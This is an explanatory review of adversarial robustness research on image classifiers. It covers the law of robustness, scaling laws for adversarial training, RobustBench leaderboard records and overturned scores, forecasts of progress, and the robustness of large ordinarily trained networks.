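On ImageNet, a ResNet-152 reached 78.9% clean accuracy with ordinary training. With adversarial training, the same architecture reached about 42% robust accuracy against 2,000-step PGD. Going from 152 to 338 layers added 2.4 points of robust accuracy under adversarial training, whereas it added only 0.5 points of clean accuracy under ordinary training. Robust accuracy was still rising at 638 layers. Xie and Yuille concluded that networks considered deep for ordinary training are still shallow for adversarial training.

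Part of this contrast arises because the adversarially trained network had more errors to remove. The adversarially trained ResNet-152 failed on 58% of attacked pictures, while the ordinary one failed on 21% of unaltered pictures. The extra layers removed about 4% of the adversarially trained network's errors and about 2% of the ordinary network's. Depth did help robustness more, but by a factor closer to two than to five.

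These robust accuracies are not comparable with those on RobustBench. The budget of 16/255 is four times the leaderboard's, but the attacker had the harder task of making the network give a specific wrong label, chosen at random from the 1,000 classes.

Greater depth also offset some of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training. The adversarially trained ResNet-638 had a clean accuracy of 68.7%, 6.1 points higher than the adversarially trained ResNet-152. This gain made up more than a third of the loss.

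Some details of the training procedure affected robust accuracy far more than depth did. When Xie and Yuille trained a ResNet-152 on a mixture of attacked and unaltered pictures, its robust accuracy was 20.9%. When they removed the unaltered pictures, it rose to 39.2%. They traced the problem to batch normalisation, a component that rescales a network's intermediate values using averages over the current batch. Attacked and unaltered pictures produce different averages, so the averages of a mixture suit neither. When they kept the mixture but gave each kind of picture its own normalisation, robust accuracy was 38.3%. The problem didn't appear at a budget of 8/255.

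### The law of robustness

Experiments can show that larger networks tend to be more robust, but not that size is necessary. Bubeck and Sellke proved that it is necessary when robustness is measured by how quickly a network's output can change as its input changes.

Suppose a network returns a single number f(x) and chooses between two classes by its sign. Its Lipschitz constant is the smallest L for which

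$$|f(x)-f(x')|\le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

holds for every pair of pictures, where ‖x − x′‖ is the Euclidean distance between them. If f(x) = 1 and L = 2, no change shorter than ½ can flip the label. If L = 50, a change of length 1/50 may be enough. The theorem uses units in which typical pictures are roughly a distance of 1 apart, so a robust network should have an L that isn't much larger than 1.

Take n training pictures with d values each, and a network with p weights. The labels contain some noise with variance σ², so even an ideal predictor has an average squared error of σ². If a network's training error is below σ² by a margin η, it must have memorised some of the noise. Bubeck and Sellke prove that, with high probability, every network that does this satisfies

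$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\eta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

where ≳ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 and d = 3,072. If the factor η/σ is also left out, a network with one weight per training picture has a Lipschitz constant of at least 55. With 100 weights per picture the bound is 5.5, and it reaches 1 at 3,072 weights per picture, or 154 million in total. The classical rule of thumb is that n weights are enough to fit n labels. Fitting them smoothly takes about d times as many.

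The proof relies on isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions, including Gaussians and the uniform distribution on a sphere. On such a distribution, a function that changes slowly is almost constant. The probability that f(x) differs from its average by t or more is at most 2exp(−dt²/2cL²), where c depends on the distribution. The argument is easiest to follow when the labels are coin tosses, +1 or −1, and the network has to reproduce all of them:

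1. Since f is almost constant, it can't equal +1 on a large share of pictures and −1 on another large share. At least one of the two values has a probability of at most about exp(−d/L²).
2. Around half of the labels have that rare value. The chance that one particular function fits all n labels is therefore at most about exp(−nd/L²), ignoring constants.
3. A network with p weights can represent infinitely many functions. But if we round each weight to a fine grid, only about eᵖ noticeably different functions remain, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.
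4. The chance that any of these functions fits the labels is at most eᵖ × exp(−nd/L²), or exp(p − nd/L²). This is tiny unless L² is at least about nd/p.

Real labels are only partly random, so the full proof applies the same reasoning to the random part, the noise. If the training error is below the noise variance σ², the network's outputs must correlate with that noise, which isn't possible for a smooth function with few weights.

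The theorem also rules out distillation as a shortcut. Developers often use this technique, which trains a small network to imitate a large one, but the large network's size improves the small network's bound by only a logarithmic factor.

Bubeck and Sellke use an example to show that the law is close to the best possible. Their function has a bump around each training picture, with the height and sign of its label, and is zero everywhere else. It fits every label, has a Lipschitz constant of around 1, and takes n(d + 1) parameters, about as few as the law allows. But a new picture is at least a distance of 1 from every training picture, so the function is zero there and predicts nothing. With nd weights, a smooth fit is possible, but training may not find one, and a smooth fit may still fail on new pictures.

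### Applying the law to MNIST and ImageNet

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with the MNIST experiment in a discussion they called "highly speculative". MNIST has 60,000 training pictures of 784 pixels, so nd is 47 million. However, pictures of digits vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways, and the relevant d is probably this smaller number, the effective dimension. If the effective dimension is between 15 and 150, nd is between about one million and ten million weights.

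The networks in the experiment became robust at between 200,000 and three million weights. This is much closer to the law's range than to the tens of thousands implied by the classical rule. The match is only rough, since robust accuracy reached 90% at about a fifth of the smallest predicted size.

For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke took 14 million pictures with about 200,000 values each and assumed that the effective dimension is a couple of orders of magnitude smaller. Under their law, a robust network then needs at least 10 to 100 billion weights. Networks trained for robustness on ImageNet at the time had between 100 million and one billion. Bubeck and Sellke therefore raised the possibility that robust ImageNet classifiers didn't exist yet simply because the networks were about 100 times too small.

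That would be excellent news for the view that scale closes the gap, but the estimate depends heavily on its inputs. One study that Bubeck and Sellke cite puts ImageNet's effective dimension at about 40. They warn that this may be too low for their purposes, because tightly clustered pictures can behave as if they had more dimensions. The 14 million pictures are also the whole ImageNet collection, while the standard benchmark with 1,000 classes has only about 1.3 million for training. The number of weights that the law requires, nd, varies with these choices by a factor of more than 500:

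| Training pictures | Effective dimension 40 | Effective dimension 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 52 million | 2.6 billion |
| 14 million | 560 million | 28 billion |

For three of the four combinations, existing networks were already large enough or within a factor of about three to thirty of the required size. Only the combination that Bubeck and Sellke chose gives their headline figure.

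They listed several other reasons for caution:

- The theorem needs a value for the label noise, and it isn't obvious what this means for photographs. They tentatively equated it with the error rate of good ordinary classifiers, a couple of percent on MNIST.
- The law relates training error to the Lipschitz constant, whereas the experiments measured accuracy on new pictures under attack. They called the relationship between these quantities a "fantastic open problem".
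- The theorem uses Euclidean distance, while the experiments used an ℓ∞ budget. They expected a similar law to hold for ℓ∞ but did not prove one.
- A network can escape the law if training stops before it starts to fit the noise. Stopping early does in fact help in adversarial training, because it prevents robust overfitting.

### Later versions of the law

In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023) dropped the assumption of isoperimetry and proved a lower bound of order √(n/p) on the Lipschitz constant for any distribution of pictures within a bounded region. The factor d disappears because a slowly changing function need not be almost constant on an arbitrary distribution. Roughly n weights may therefore be enough to fit some datasets smoothly.

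This undermines the ImageNet estimate, which needs the factor d, but it doesn't contradict Bubeck and Sellke, since both results are lower bounds and the weaker one covers more distributions. Wu and colleagues point out that networks with about a million weights can robustly fit the CIFAR-10 training images, and that 10 to 100 million weights are enough for ImageNet's, but fitting training images robustly is little evidence of robustness on new ones.

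Wu and colleagues also prove that L must be at least of order n^(1/d), however many weights the model has. When very many pictures lie in a space with few dimensions, some nearly coincide but have different noisy labels, so a function that fits them must change steeply. They suggest using fewer pictures when a dataset is too large for its dimension.

Image datasets are far from that point. For n = 14 million images, n^(1/d) is only 1.5 if the effective dimension d is 40, and 1.01 if d is 2,000.

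More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, took up the open problem of how the law relates to robustness on new pictures. They start from the fact that nobody can predict the noise in new labels, so the average error on new pictures can't fall below σ². If a network's training error R is below σ², and it is smooth enough to keep its error low under attack, it must do worse on new pictures than on training pictures. For attacks of Euclidean length up to ρ, the difference is at least

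$$\sigma^2-\big(\sqrt{R}+L\rho\big)^2$$

For example, the gap is at least 0.0375 when σ² = 0.10, R = 0.04 and Lρ = 0.05. A model that smoothly fits noisy training labels can therefore look more robust than it is.

More and colleagues then ask whether taking attacks into account changes the smallest possible Lipschitz constant. It remains of order n^(1/d) when they consider all functions of a given smoothness together, but it also depends on the length of the attack when they consider only those with a small error. This connects the law to performance under attack, but still doesn't give a number of weights that guarantees robustness.

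### Comparing the law with trained networks

A CIFAR-10 model's size can be checked against the law without guessing the effective dimension, because nd is only 154 million even if all 3,072 values count. The architecture that reached 57.14% robust accuracy when trained on CIFAR-10 alone has 267 million weights. That is more than the law requires, although the theorem's unspecified constants leave some room for doubt, and the model still failed on more than 40% of test pictures under attack.

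It was not obvious that adding weights would help, because the law concerns the fit to the training data, and the CIFAR-10 network in Schmidt and colleagues' study lacked robustness only on new images.

Training on generated pictures made networks much more robust, even though they had far fewer weights per picture. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in Bartoldson and colleagues' study has 366 million weights and trained on 300 million different generated pictures, which is 1.2 weights per picture. This doesn't violate the law, because the network saw each generated picture only once or twice during training and so had little opportunity to memorise the noise in the labels.

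Testing the ImageNet estimate directly would require adversarially training a network with at least ten billion weights. If that network were still far from robust, the result wouldn't refute the law, because the law gives only a minimum size.

### Robustness and compute

Scaling laws, which are curves fitted to the results of many training runs, are a more practical way to estimate how much size helps. Researchers extend the curves to predict the results of larger runs. They usually measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs).

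Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10, with between 36 and 266 million weights. They varied the loss, the number of attack steps, the length of training, and whether the network also trained on a million generated pictures. They then took the best accuracy under AutoAttack at each level of compute and fitted a curve:

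$$\text{robust accuracy}=C\times\text{FLOPs}^{\,0.01}$$

Ten times as much compute multiplies accuracy by only 1.023, which would raise it from 60% to about 61.4%. Electricity use grew almost in proportion to compute. Debenedetti and colleagues concluded that scaling compute is neither an effective nor an efficient way to make classifiers robust.

They also found that network size mattered more for robustness when training used generated pictures, which fits Wang and colleagues' suspicion that their smaller network couldn't make use of all its generated pictures. The choice of loss and whether to average the weights during training made a large difference without generated pictures but mattered less with them.

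The curve was a poor forecast. The best of the 320 networks reached 60.14%, and on the curve, reaching 73.7% would take several hundred million times as much compute. Even if the true exponent were 0.015, rounded down to 0.01, it would take about 800,000 times as much. A year later, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% with, by a rough estimate, 35 times the compute of the most compute-intensive set-up in the earlier study.

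The main reason is probably that Debenedetti and colleagues had only a million generated images, while Bartoldson and colleagues had hundreds of millions of better ones. Debenedetti and colleagues' training runs may also have been weaker than they should have been. They repeated Gowal and colleagues' procedure as closely as they could but reached only 59.92%, compared with the published 63.58%, and never found out why. On their own curve, closing that gap would take about 400 times as much compute. They also trained each network only once and used only one dataset, CIFAR-10.

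### A scaling law for size, data and picture quality

Bartoldson and colleagues separated the effects that the simpler curve had combined. They trained WideResNets, which are ResNets with more filters per layer, in eight sizes from 6 to 316 million weights. The networks trained on between 5 and 100 million generated pictures from seven generator settings. The quality of these pictures, measured by FID, ranged from 1.65 to 35.54, where lower is better and 0 would mean that the generated pictures matched real ones statistically. With the fitted values filled in, their main formula is

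$$L=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89\,(1+F)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}}+0.48\,(1+F)^{0.16}$$

L is the loss on CIFAR-10 test pictures, combining performance with and without an attack. N is the number of weights, D is the number of pictures shown during training, and F is the FID. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the data grow. The last term is a floor that neither a larger network nor more data can lower. Poorer pictures raise this floor and reduce how much the loss falls with more data.

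They fitted five of the constants to networks trained on the best generator's images, then fitted the two exponents of 1 + F using three other generators. The formula then predicted the losses of networks trained with two generators they had not used for fitting.

A separate straight line converts loss to robust accuracy:

$$\text{robust accuracy}\approx 1.2575-0.7496\,L$$

Their most robust network had 366 million weights and was trained on 500 million generated pictures, some of them more than once. For an FID of 1.65, the three terms are about 0.059, 0.075 and 0.561, which add up to a loss of 0.695. On the line, this loss corresponds to a robust accuracy of 73.7%.

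The network's actual accuracy under AutoAttack was 73.71%. The close match is partly luck, because the line predicts accuracy under a PGD attack, which is usually about one point higher than under AutoAttack. The calculation also shows that more than 80% of the remaining loss is in the floor, which a larger network can't reduce.

The network's clean accuracy was 93.68%, 20.0 points higher than its robust accuracy. The gap for Wang and colleagues' best network was 22.6 points. The smaller gap supports the prediction that scale combined with adversarial training narrows the difference between clean and robust accuracy.

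Larger networks did not always do better, though. Bartoldson and colleagues found that Wang and colleagues' network, with 267 million weights, was too large for the compute used to train it. With the same compute, a network of 79 million weights trained on more pictures reached 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the larger network. When the pictures are good, the number of weights and the number of pictures should grow at about the same rate as compute increases. When the pictures are poor, more of any extra compute should go into enlarging the network, because additional pictures help less.

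A developer who wants a network that uses less compute to run can choose an even smaller one. According to the formula, halving the best size for a given budget and training for longer to compensate takes only about 10% more compute.

### The predicted plateau

The floor in the formula implies that robust accuracy will level off. With an unlimited network and unlimited perfect pictures, the loss would still be 0.48, or about 90% robust accuracy. With unlimited pictures of the best available quality, the loss would be 0.56, or about 84% robust accuracy. The next table shows the best accuracy for a given amount of compute, calculated from the published constants and assuming that the developer divides the compute optimally between weights and pictures.

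| Training compute (FLOPs) | Best generator in the study (FID 1.65) | Perfect pictures (FID 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 73% | 78% |
| 10²³ | 78% | 83% |
| 10²⁵ | 80% | 86% |
| 10³⁰ | 83% | 89% |
| Unlimited | 84% | 90% |

The network that scored 73.71% used about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs. With the same image generator, about 7,000 times as much compute would add only six or seven percentage points. At least at the scale of current networks, increasing compute a hundredfold would help less than making the generated images perfect.

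Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance on this task would take roughly 10³⁰ FLOPs, even with unlimited CIFAR-10 images. 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024 would need about 3,000 years to do that much computation. Under the published constants, the best use of this compute is to train a network with around three trillion weights on some 45 trillion small images.

These figures are much less certain than their precision suggests. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted three formulas to their results. For 10²⁵ FLOPs and a generator of nearly the best quality, the formulas predict losses of 0.50, 0.61 and 0.63, which correspond to robust accuracies of 88%, 80% and 79%. The 88% prediction comes from a power law with no minimum loss, so it could never produce a plateau. The other two formulas assume a minimum loss, and the experiments determined only its value. For perfect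 pictures, one puts the plateau at 90% and the other at 87%.

All these predictions also extrapolate the relationship between loss and accuracy well beyond the networks that Bartoldson and colleagues trained. They used only WideResNets and CIFAR-10, and recommended testing the pattern on other architectures and datasets. A better architecture or training method could change every constant in the formula, so the 10³⁰ figure is an estimate of what current methods would require, not a limit on robustness.

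The plateau has some independent support. In a small test, people correctly labelled only about 90% of the pictures that AutoAttack had altered to try to fool the 73.71% network. This figure assumes that they would correctly label every picture that the network did. If some attacked pictures no longer show their original class, even a perfect classifier could not score 100%, and part of the remaining gap comes from a flaw in the benchmark.

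## Leaderboard scores and the forecasts made about them

The simplest measure of progress is the best robust accuracy reached on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The table gives the main steps, with the scores that RobustBench listed on 2 April 2026. Most of the methods are familiar from the work on data and model size, but Shengyun Peng and colleagues took the record in 2023 by modifying the WideResNet architecture, and *MeanSparse* (2024), by Sajjad Amini and colleagues, introduced an add-on for networks already trained adversarially.

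| Year | Method | Added pictures | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues | None | 44.04% |
| 2019 | Carmon and colleagues | 500,000 real | 59.53% |
| 2020 | *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training* | Real | 65.87% |
| March 2021 | *Fixing Data Augmentation* | Real | 66.56% |
| 2023 | Wang and colleagues | 50 million generated | 70.69% |
| 2023 | Peng and colleagues | 50 million generated | 71.07% |
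| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million generated | 73.71% |
| 2024 | *MeanSparse*, added to the previous network | 300 million generated | 75.28% under AutoAttack, 73.10% under a stronger attack |

Some of these scores are lower than the ones in the original papers. Carmon and colleagues, for example, reported 62.5%, but their model scored three points lower under AutoAttack.

The record rose by 22.5 points in less than four years, then by about seven points in the next three, and it has not changed since 2024. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues called their result "far from satisfactory". In 2023 Debenedetti and colleagues used the same words about the best networks of that year, although the record had risen by 27 points.

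The records of 2019 to 2021 all relied on real pictures from outside CIFAR-10. RobustBench doesn't count generated pictures as extra data, and the best score without extra data rose from 57.14% in October 2020 to 64.58% in March 2021 and 66.10% later that year. Networks trained without real outside pictures had almost caught up by the time the overall record stalled, and they have held that record since 2023.

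The leaderboard has grown little since 2024. It listed 94 defended classifiers when Nicholas Carlini, one of the researchers who exposed obfuscated gradients, copied the table into a test for language models that year. By April 2026 it listed 98, and all four additions dated from 2024. *VanillaBench* found no newer entries in July 2026.

A leaderboard record that stands for years doesn't prove that nobody has built a better classifier. Huang and colleagues reported gains on CIFAR-10 in 2026, but their method isn't on the leaderboard. Debenedetti and colleagues also point out that the best networks are often very large and come from industrial laboratories with big computing budgets. A record can stand because the few groups that could afford to beat it are working on something else.

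### Scores that did not survive a stronger attack

RobustBench ranks classifiers by the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced. The *MeanSparse* network has the highest accuracy under AutoAttack alone, 75.28%, but it ranks second because another attack lowered its accuracy to 73.10%. Croce and colleagues invite outside researchers to submit attacks designed for a particular defence, because developers might otherwise tune their defences to AutoAttack.

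*MeanSparse* adds an operation at a network's activation functions, which transform its internal values between layers. The operation reduces how much these values vary around their averages. According to the paper, this barely affects the network's usefulness on normal pictures but removes much of the disturbance an attack causes.

The likely weakness is that an operation which replaces every value near the average with the average itself is flat in that region, so it gives PGD no gradient to follow. The stronger attack combines AutoAttack's two PGD versions with the substitute-gradient technique that Athalye and colleagues had used in 2018. On CIFAR-10 and on RobustBench's separate CIFAR-100 list, the results were as follows:

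| Original network | On its own | With *MeanSparse*, AutoAttack | With *MeanSparse*, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Peng and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Wang and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases the apparent gain disappeared, and the score fell below the original network's. All of these scores are upper bounds, so they can't show that the add-on makes a network weaker, but they also provide no evidence that it helps.

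In an earlier case, a classifier from late 2021 added a component based on differential equations to a network from *Fixing Data Augmentation*. It scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, well above the record at the time, but RobustBench marked the evaluation as potentially unreliable. Adversarial images made by attacking the original network lowered the new classifier's accuracy to 64.20%.

Plain adversarially trained networks have held up much better. For eleven of them, RobustBench lists a second evaluation that combined AutoAttack with MultiTargeted, the attack Uesato and colleagues relied on. This lowered their scores by at most 0.13 points. Bartoldson and colleagues' 73.71% is the score of such a network, so it is probably close to the true figure, although a better attack could still lower it.

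The 73.71% score may also understate the network's robustness. Three members of Bartoldson's team and the language model GPT-4 tried to label the 2,629 attacked pictures that the network had got wrong. The team counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. It found 727 pictures invalid. In 39% of those, the attack had produced what looked like an object of another class, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. Excluding all 727 invalid pictures raises the network's score to 79.49%.

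The team looked for invalid pictures only among the network's failures, so that adjustment could only raise its score. The panel also had only three members, all colleagues. Even after the adjustment, the network failed on 1,902 pictures that people could still recognise, about a fifth of the valid total.

### What forecasters expected

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley set up a contest on Hypermind, which pays people for accurate forecasts. Between 60 and 70 forecasters predicted the best results on four benchmarks as of 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. One benchmark was robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The other three measured capabilities: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects) and Something Something v2 (video classification).

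| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Robustness was the only benchmark where progress was slower than the forecasters expected. They had given full probability distributions, and the results for MATH and MMLU were outside their 90% intervals. The robustness result was within the range they had thought plausible, but towards the low end.

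The leaderboard's dates make the forecasting error look worse. The 66.6% network dates from March 2021, five months before the contest opened. The forecasters expected the record to rise by almost four points in about ten months, but it didn't rise.

Their forecast was reasonable given what they knew. Between 2017 and March 2021 the record had risen by about six points a year, so 70.4% allowed for a slowdown. Wang and colleagues passed that level in 2023 with 70.69%. At 3.8 points a year, the pace implied by the first forecast, the record would have reached about 82% in June 2025, but the best score by then was 73.71%.

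On MATH, by contrast, language models improved faster than the forecasters expected. The forecasts were 21% by June 2023, 31% by June 2024 and 52% by June 2025. Models almost reached the 2025 figure in June 2022, and a year later the best result that met the contest's rules was 69.6%.

Steinhardt found the contrast somewhat worrying because it suggested that capabilities were improving quickly and safety properties slowly. The June 2022 results alone are weak support for this. The paper with the 50.3% result on MATH came out on the day of the deadline, and the previous best was about 7%. If the paper had come out a day later, the forecasters would have been too optimistic about MATH as well. And if nobody had found the transfer attack on the classifier with the differential equations, its 71.28% score would have made them slightly too pessimistic about robustness. Results from the following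 years are stronger support, because MATH scores stayed far ahead of the forecasts while the robustness record rose slowly.

The incentives were also small. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000 for all four years, or roughly $20 per person for each forecast. Hypermind's interface limited how wide a distribution people could enter, so some forecasters may have looked more confident than they were. Low pay can't explain everything, though. Steinhardt paid Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record, around $2,500 for a separate forecast on MATH, and the 50.3% reached in 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of its forecast for 2026.

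A forecast of 70.4% means that the best classifier would still fail on about three in ten attacked pictures, so these forecasters expected gradual progress rather than a quick end to the problem. Adversarially trained networks hold all the records in question, so the forecasters were in effect predicting how far adversarial training would get with more data, larger networks and better methods. They did not have to predict whether ordinary training would produce robustness by itself, so their forecasts concern only one version of the view that scale would fix adversarial examples.

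A more ambitious prediction concerns attackers who can use any picture, instead of small changes to an existing one. In December 2024, the median answer from 77 forecasters to the Metaculus question *When will image recognition be made robust against unrestricted adversaries?* was 25 August 2026. They gave a one-in-four chance that it would happen before 29 July 2024, a date already past, so some of the forecasts were probably out of date. The median date has now passed too. The best network on RobustBench still mislabels more than a quarter of CIFAR-10 pictures even when the attacker can change each value by at most eight.

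### What robust networks give up

*VanillaBench* compares the clean accuracy of ordinary models with that of 186 robust models from four RobustBench lists. Three use the familiar ℓ∞ budgets. The fourth limits the Euclidean length of the whole change to 0.5, which is a weaker threat because changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 gives a length of 1.74. The gaps below are in percentage points of clean accuracy.

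| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Mean gap to the best ordinary model | Mean gap to the same architecture with ordinary training | Most robust model's gap to the best ordinary model of its year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, length 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 7.9 | 5.9 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 12.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 14.0 | 21.0 |

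The most robust model on each list is a *MeanSparse* network, because *VanillaBench* ranks by accuracy under AutoAttack. This hardly matters for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where Bartoldson and colleagues' network is behind the best ordinary model by 5.9 points with the MeanSparse add-on and 5.8 without it.

The comparison with the best ordinary model exaggerates how much adversarial training lowers accuracy. The best ordinary model on ImageNet, CoCa, scores 91.0% and learned from a huge collection of images and text, while 29 of the 30 robust models used no additional data. *VanillaBench* also calculates the gaps with a filter meant to exclude models trained on outside data, but the filter relies on a label in the source table and does not remove CoCa.

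Comparing networks of the same architecture is fairer, and it reduces the average loss of accuracy by about a third on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and by about half on ImageNet and CIFAR-100. The averages in that column include only exact matches, 41 for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 but only ten for CIFAR-100. For many of the other networks, nobody has published an accuracy with ordinary training, so *VanillaBench* substitutes a related architecture. For example, it compares WideResNet-70-16, which Wang and colleagues used, with the much smaller WideResNet-40-8.

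The gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary models has narrowed since 2019. On ImageNet, the average clean accuracy of new robust models rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024, and the gap between that average and the year's best ordinary model shrank from 25.0 points to 13.7. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the gap fell from 12.4 points in 2019 to 6.3 in 2023, then rose to 8.1 in 2024. Some years had only a handful of new models, so the small changes mean little.

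The comparison for 2018 is unreliable. *VanillaBench* lists 93.57% as the best ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 that year, although Mądry and colleagues had already reported 95.2% and the benchmark's own table of architectures lists a 2016 WideResNet at 96.0%. Its source for ordinary models has only 20 to 22 entries for each CIFAR dataset. Two figure captions in *VanillaBench* also conflict with its tables, but the accuracies in its text for the leading robust models match RobustBench's.

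These losses matter for judging whether scale has closed the gap between clean and robust accuracy, because the gap can also narrow when clean accuracy falls. An extreme example on RobustBench is a small network designed so that its robustness could be proved. Its clean accuracy is only 44.73% and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, a gap of 12.1 points, compared with 20.0 for Bartoldson and colleagues' network. A proof guarantees robust accuracy of at least 32.24%, so the true figure is known almost exactly.

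The robust accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' classifier is 25.8 points below 99.5%, the best ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10. That gap is a better estimate of how far the best defended classifier is from matching the best ordinary classifier's accuracy even under attack.

Developers can recover some clean accuracy by combining two networks. One classifier on RobustBench mixes the outputs of a ResNet-152 and a robust WideResNet-70-16. It has 95.23% clean accuracy and 68.06% robust accuracy, while Wang and colleagues' WideResNet-70-16 has 93.25% and 70.69%. The combination gains about two points on unaltered pictures but loses 2.6 under attack, so it still trades robust accuracy for clean accuracy.

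On CIFAR-10, a single network adversarially trained with plenty of generated pictures now loses fairly little clean accuracy. RobustBench lists a WideResNet-28-10 with ordinary training at 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues adversarially trained the same architecture with 20 million generated pictures and reached 92.44% clean accuracy and 67.31% robust accuracy.

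## Large models trained in the ordinary way

The WideResNet-28-10 that scores 0.0% after ordinary training has about 36 million weights and was trained on 50,000 small images, so its failure is weak evidence about the effect of scale. The prediction is that ordinary training will be enough for much larger networks trained on hundreds of millions of images. Google researchers trained such a network in 2019, and their results looked encouraging.

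### Noisy Student

Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019), in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, trained a "teacher" network on ImageNet's labelled pictures and used it to label pictures from JFT, an internal Google collection of about 300 million. They kept 81 million different pictures that the teacher had labelled with reasonable confidence, then trained a "student" network, at least as large as the teacher, on both sets. The teacher had labelled intact pictures, but the student was trained on distorted versions with parts of its network randomly switched off, so it had to learn to give the same answers despite the disturbance. The student then became the teacher for the next round.

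This procedure resembles the one Carmon and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, but its last step is ordinary training. The network from the third and final round, an EfficientNet-L2 with 480 million weights, had the best accuracy on ImageNet at the time. The table compares it with the same architecture trained only on ImageNet.

| Test | ImageNet only | Noisy Student |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, unaltered | 85.5% | 88.4% |
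| ImageNet-A (photographs that an earlier network got wrong) | 49.6% | 83.7% |
| ImageNet-C (blur, snow, noise and similar corruptions) | 66.6% | 77.8% |
| Ten-step PGD, ε = 16/255 | 1.1% | 4.4% |

Noisy Student raised accuracy against FGSM, the one-step attack, by 11 points at a budget of 2/255 and by more at larger budgets. Xie and colleagues wrote that the method greatly improves robustness "even without directly optimizing robustness", which almost exactly matches the prediction about ordinary training.

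The last row of the table is much less encouraging. Accuracy under PGD quadrupled, but the network still misclassified more than 95% of pictures. A ten-step attack is fairly weak, so the true accuracy may be lower. Xie and colleagues warn against comparing the result directly with other work, because their pictures were unusually large and vulnerability can grow with the number of input values. Their budget was also four times the one RobustBench uses for ImageNet. Still, in Xie and Yuille's experiments, an adversarially trained ResNet-152 with an eighth as many weights kept about 42% accuracy at the same budget, although the attacker had the harder task of producing a specific wrong label.

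### Effective robustness

The gains on corrupted and unusual pictures were large, but a more accurate network usually does better on those pictures anyway. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) separated gains in robustness from gains in accuracy using 204 ImageNet models. One of their tests was ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs that members of the team had helped collect by repeating the procedure used for the original test set. People are about equally accurate on both test sets. All 78 models trained in the ordinary way on the standard training set were less accurate on ImageNetV2, and their accuracy on the original test set predicted the drop almost perfectly.

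Effective robustness is the part of a model's accuracy on shifted pictures that this trend does not predict:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on the original test set, and acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted test set. The function β gives the acc₂ typical of ordinary models with the same acc₁.

Taori and colleagues give the example of one model whose accuracy drops from 80% to 75% on shifted pictures and another whose accuracy drops from 90% to 76%. The second model is slightly more accurate on the shifted pictures, but it loses 14 points while the first loses only 5. Suppose ordinary models with an original accuracy of 80% typically score 70% on the shifted set, and those with 90% score 82%. The first model's effective robustness is then 75 − 70 = 5 points, and the second's is 76 − 82 = −6 points.

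A method can increase a model's effective robustness and still make it less accurate on shifted pictures. If a model scores 80% on the standard test set and 70% on the shifted set, a method might change those scores to 60% and 55%. Ordinary models that score 60% on the standard set might typically score 51% on the shifted set, so the new model's effective robustness would be 4 points, but its accuracy on the shifted set would have fallen by 15 points. Adversarially trained models showed this pattern on short video clips, where a model had to classify all of about 20 neighbouring frames correctly. Their effective robustness averaged 6.7 points on one collection of clips, but adversarial training lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50s on it by an average of 8.5 points.

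Training on much larger datasets was the only method that helped on several natural shifts, and it didn't always work. On ImageNetV2, the results included the following:

| Model | Additional training data | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet pictures from 11,000 classes | 2.1 points |
| ResNeXt | One billion Instagram pictures | 1.5 points |
| EfficientNet-L2 with Noisy Student | 300 million JFT pictures | 1.1 points |
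| ResNet-101 | 300 million JFT pictures | −0.2 points |

Noisy Student reduced the expected drop in accuracy from 8.6 points to 7.5, about an eighth of the gap. The ResNet-101 was trained on the same collection and had no effective robustness, so the number of images can't be the whole explanation. Taori and colleagues also trained models on as little as 1/32 of ImageNet, and on subsets with 500, 250 or 125 classes. Smaller training sets lowered accuracy but left effective robustness on ImageNetV2 unchanged. They suggest that the variety or quality of the labels may matter, or that more data may help only when the training set is larger than ImageNet.

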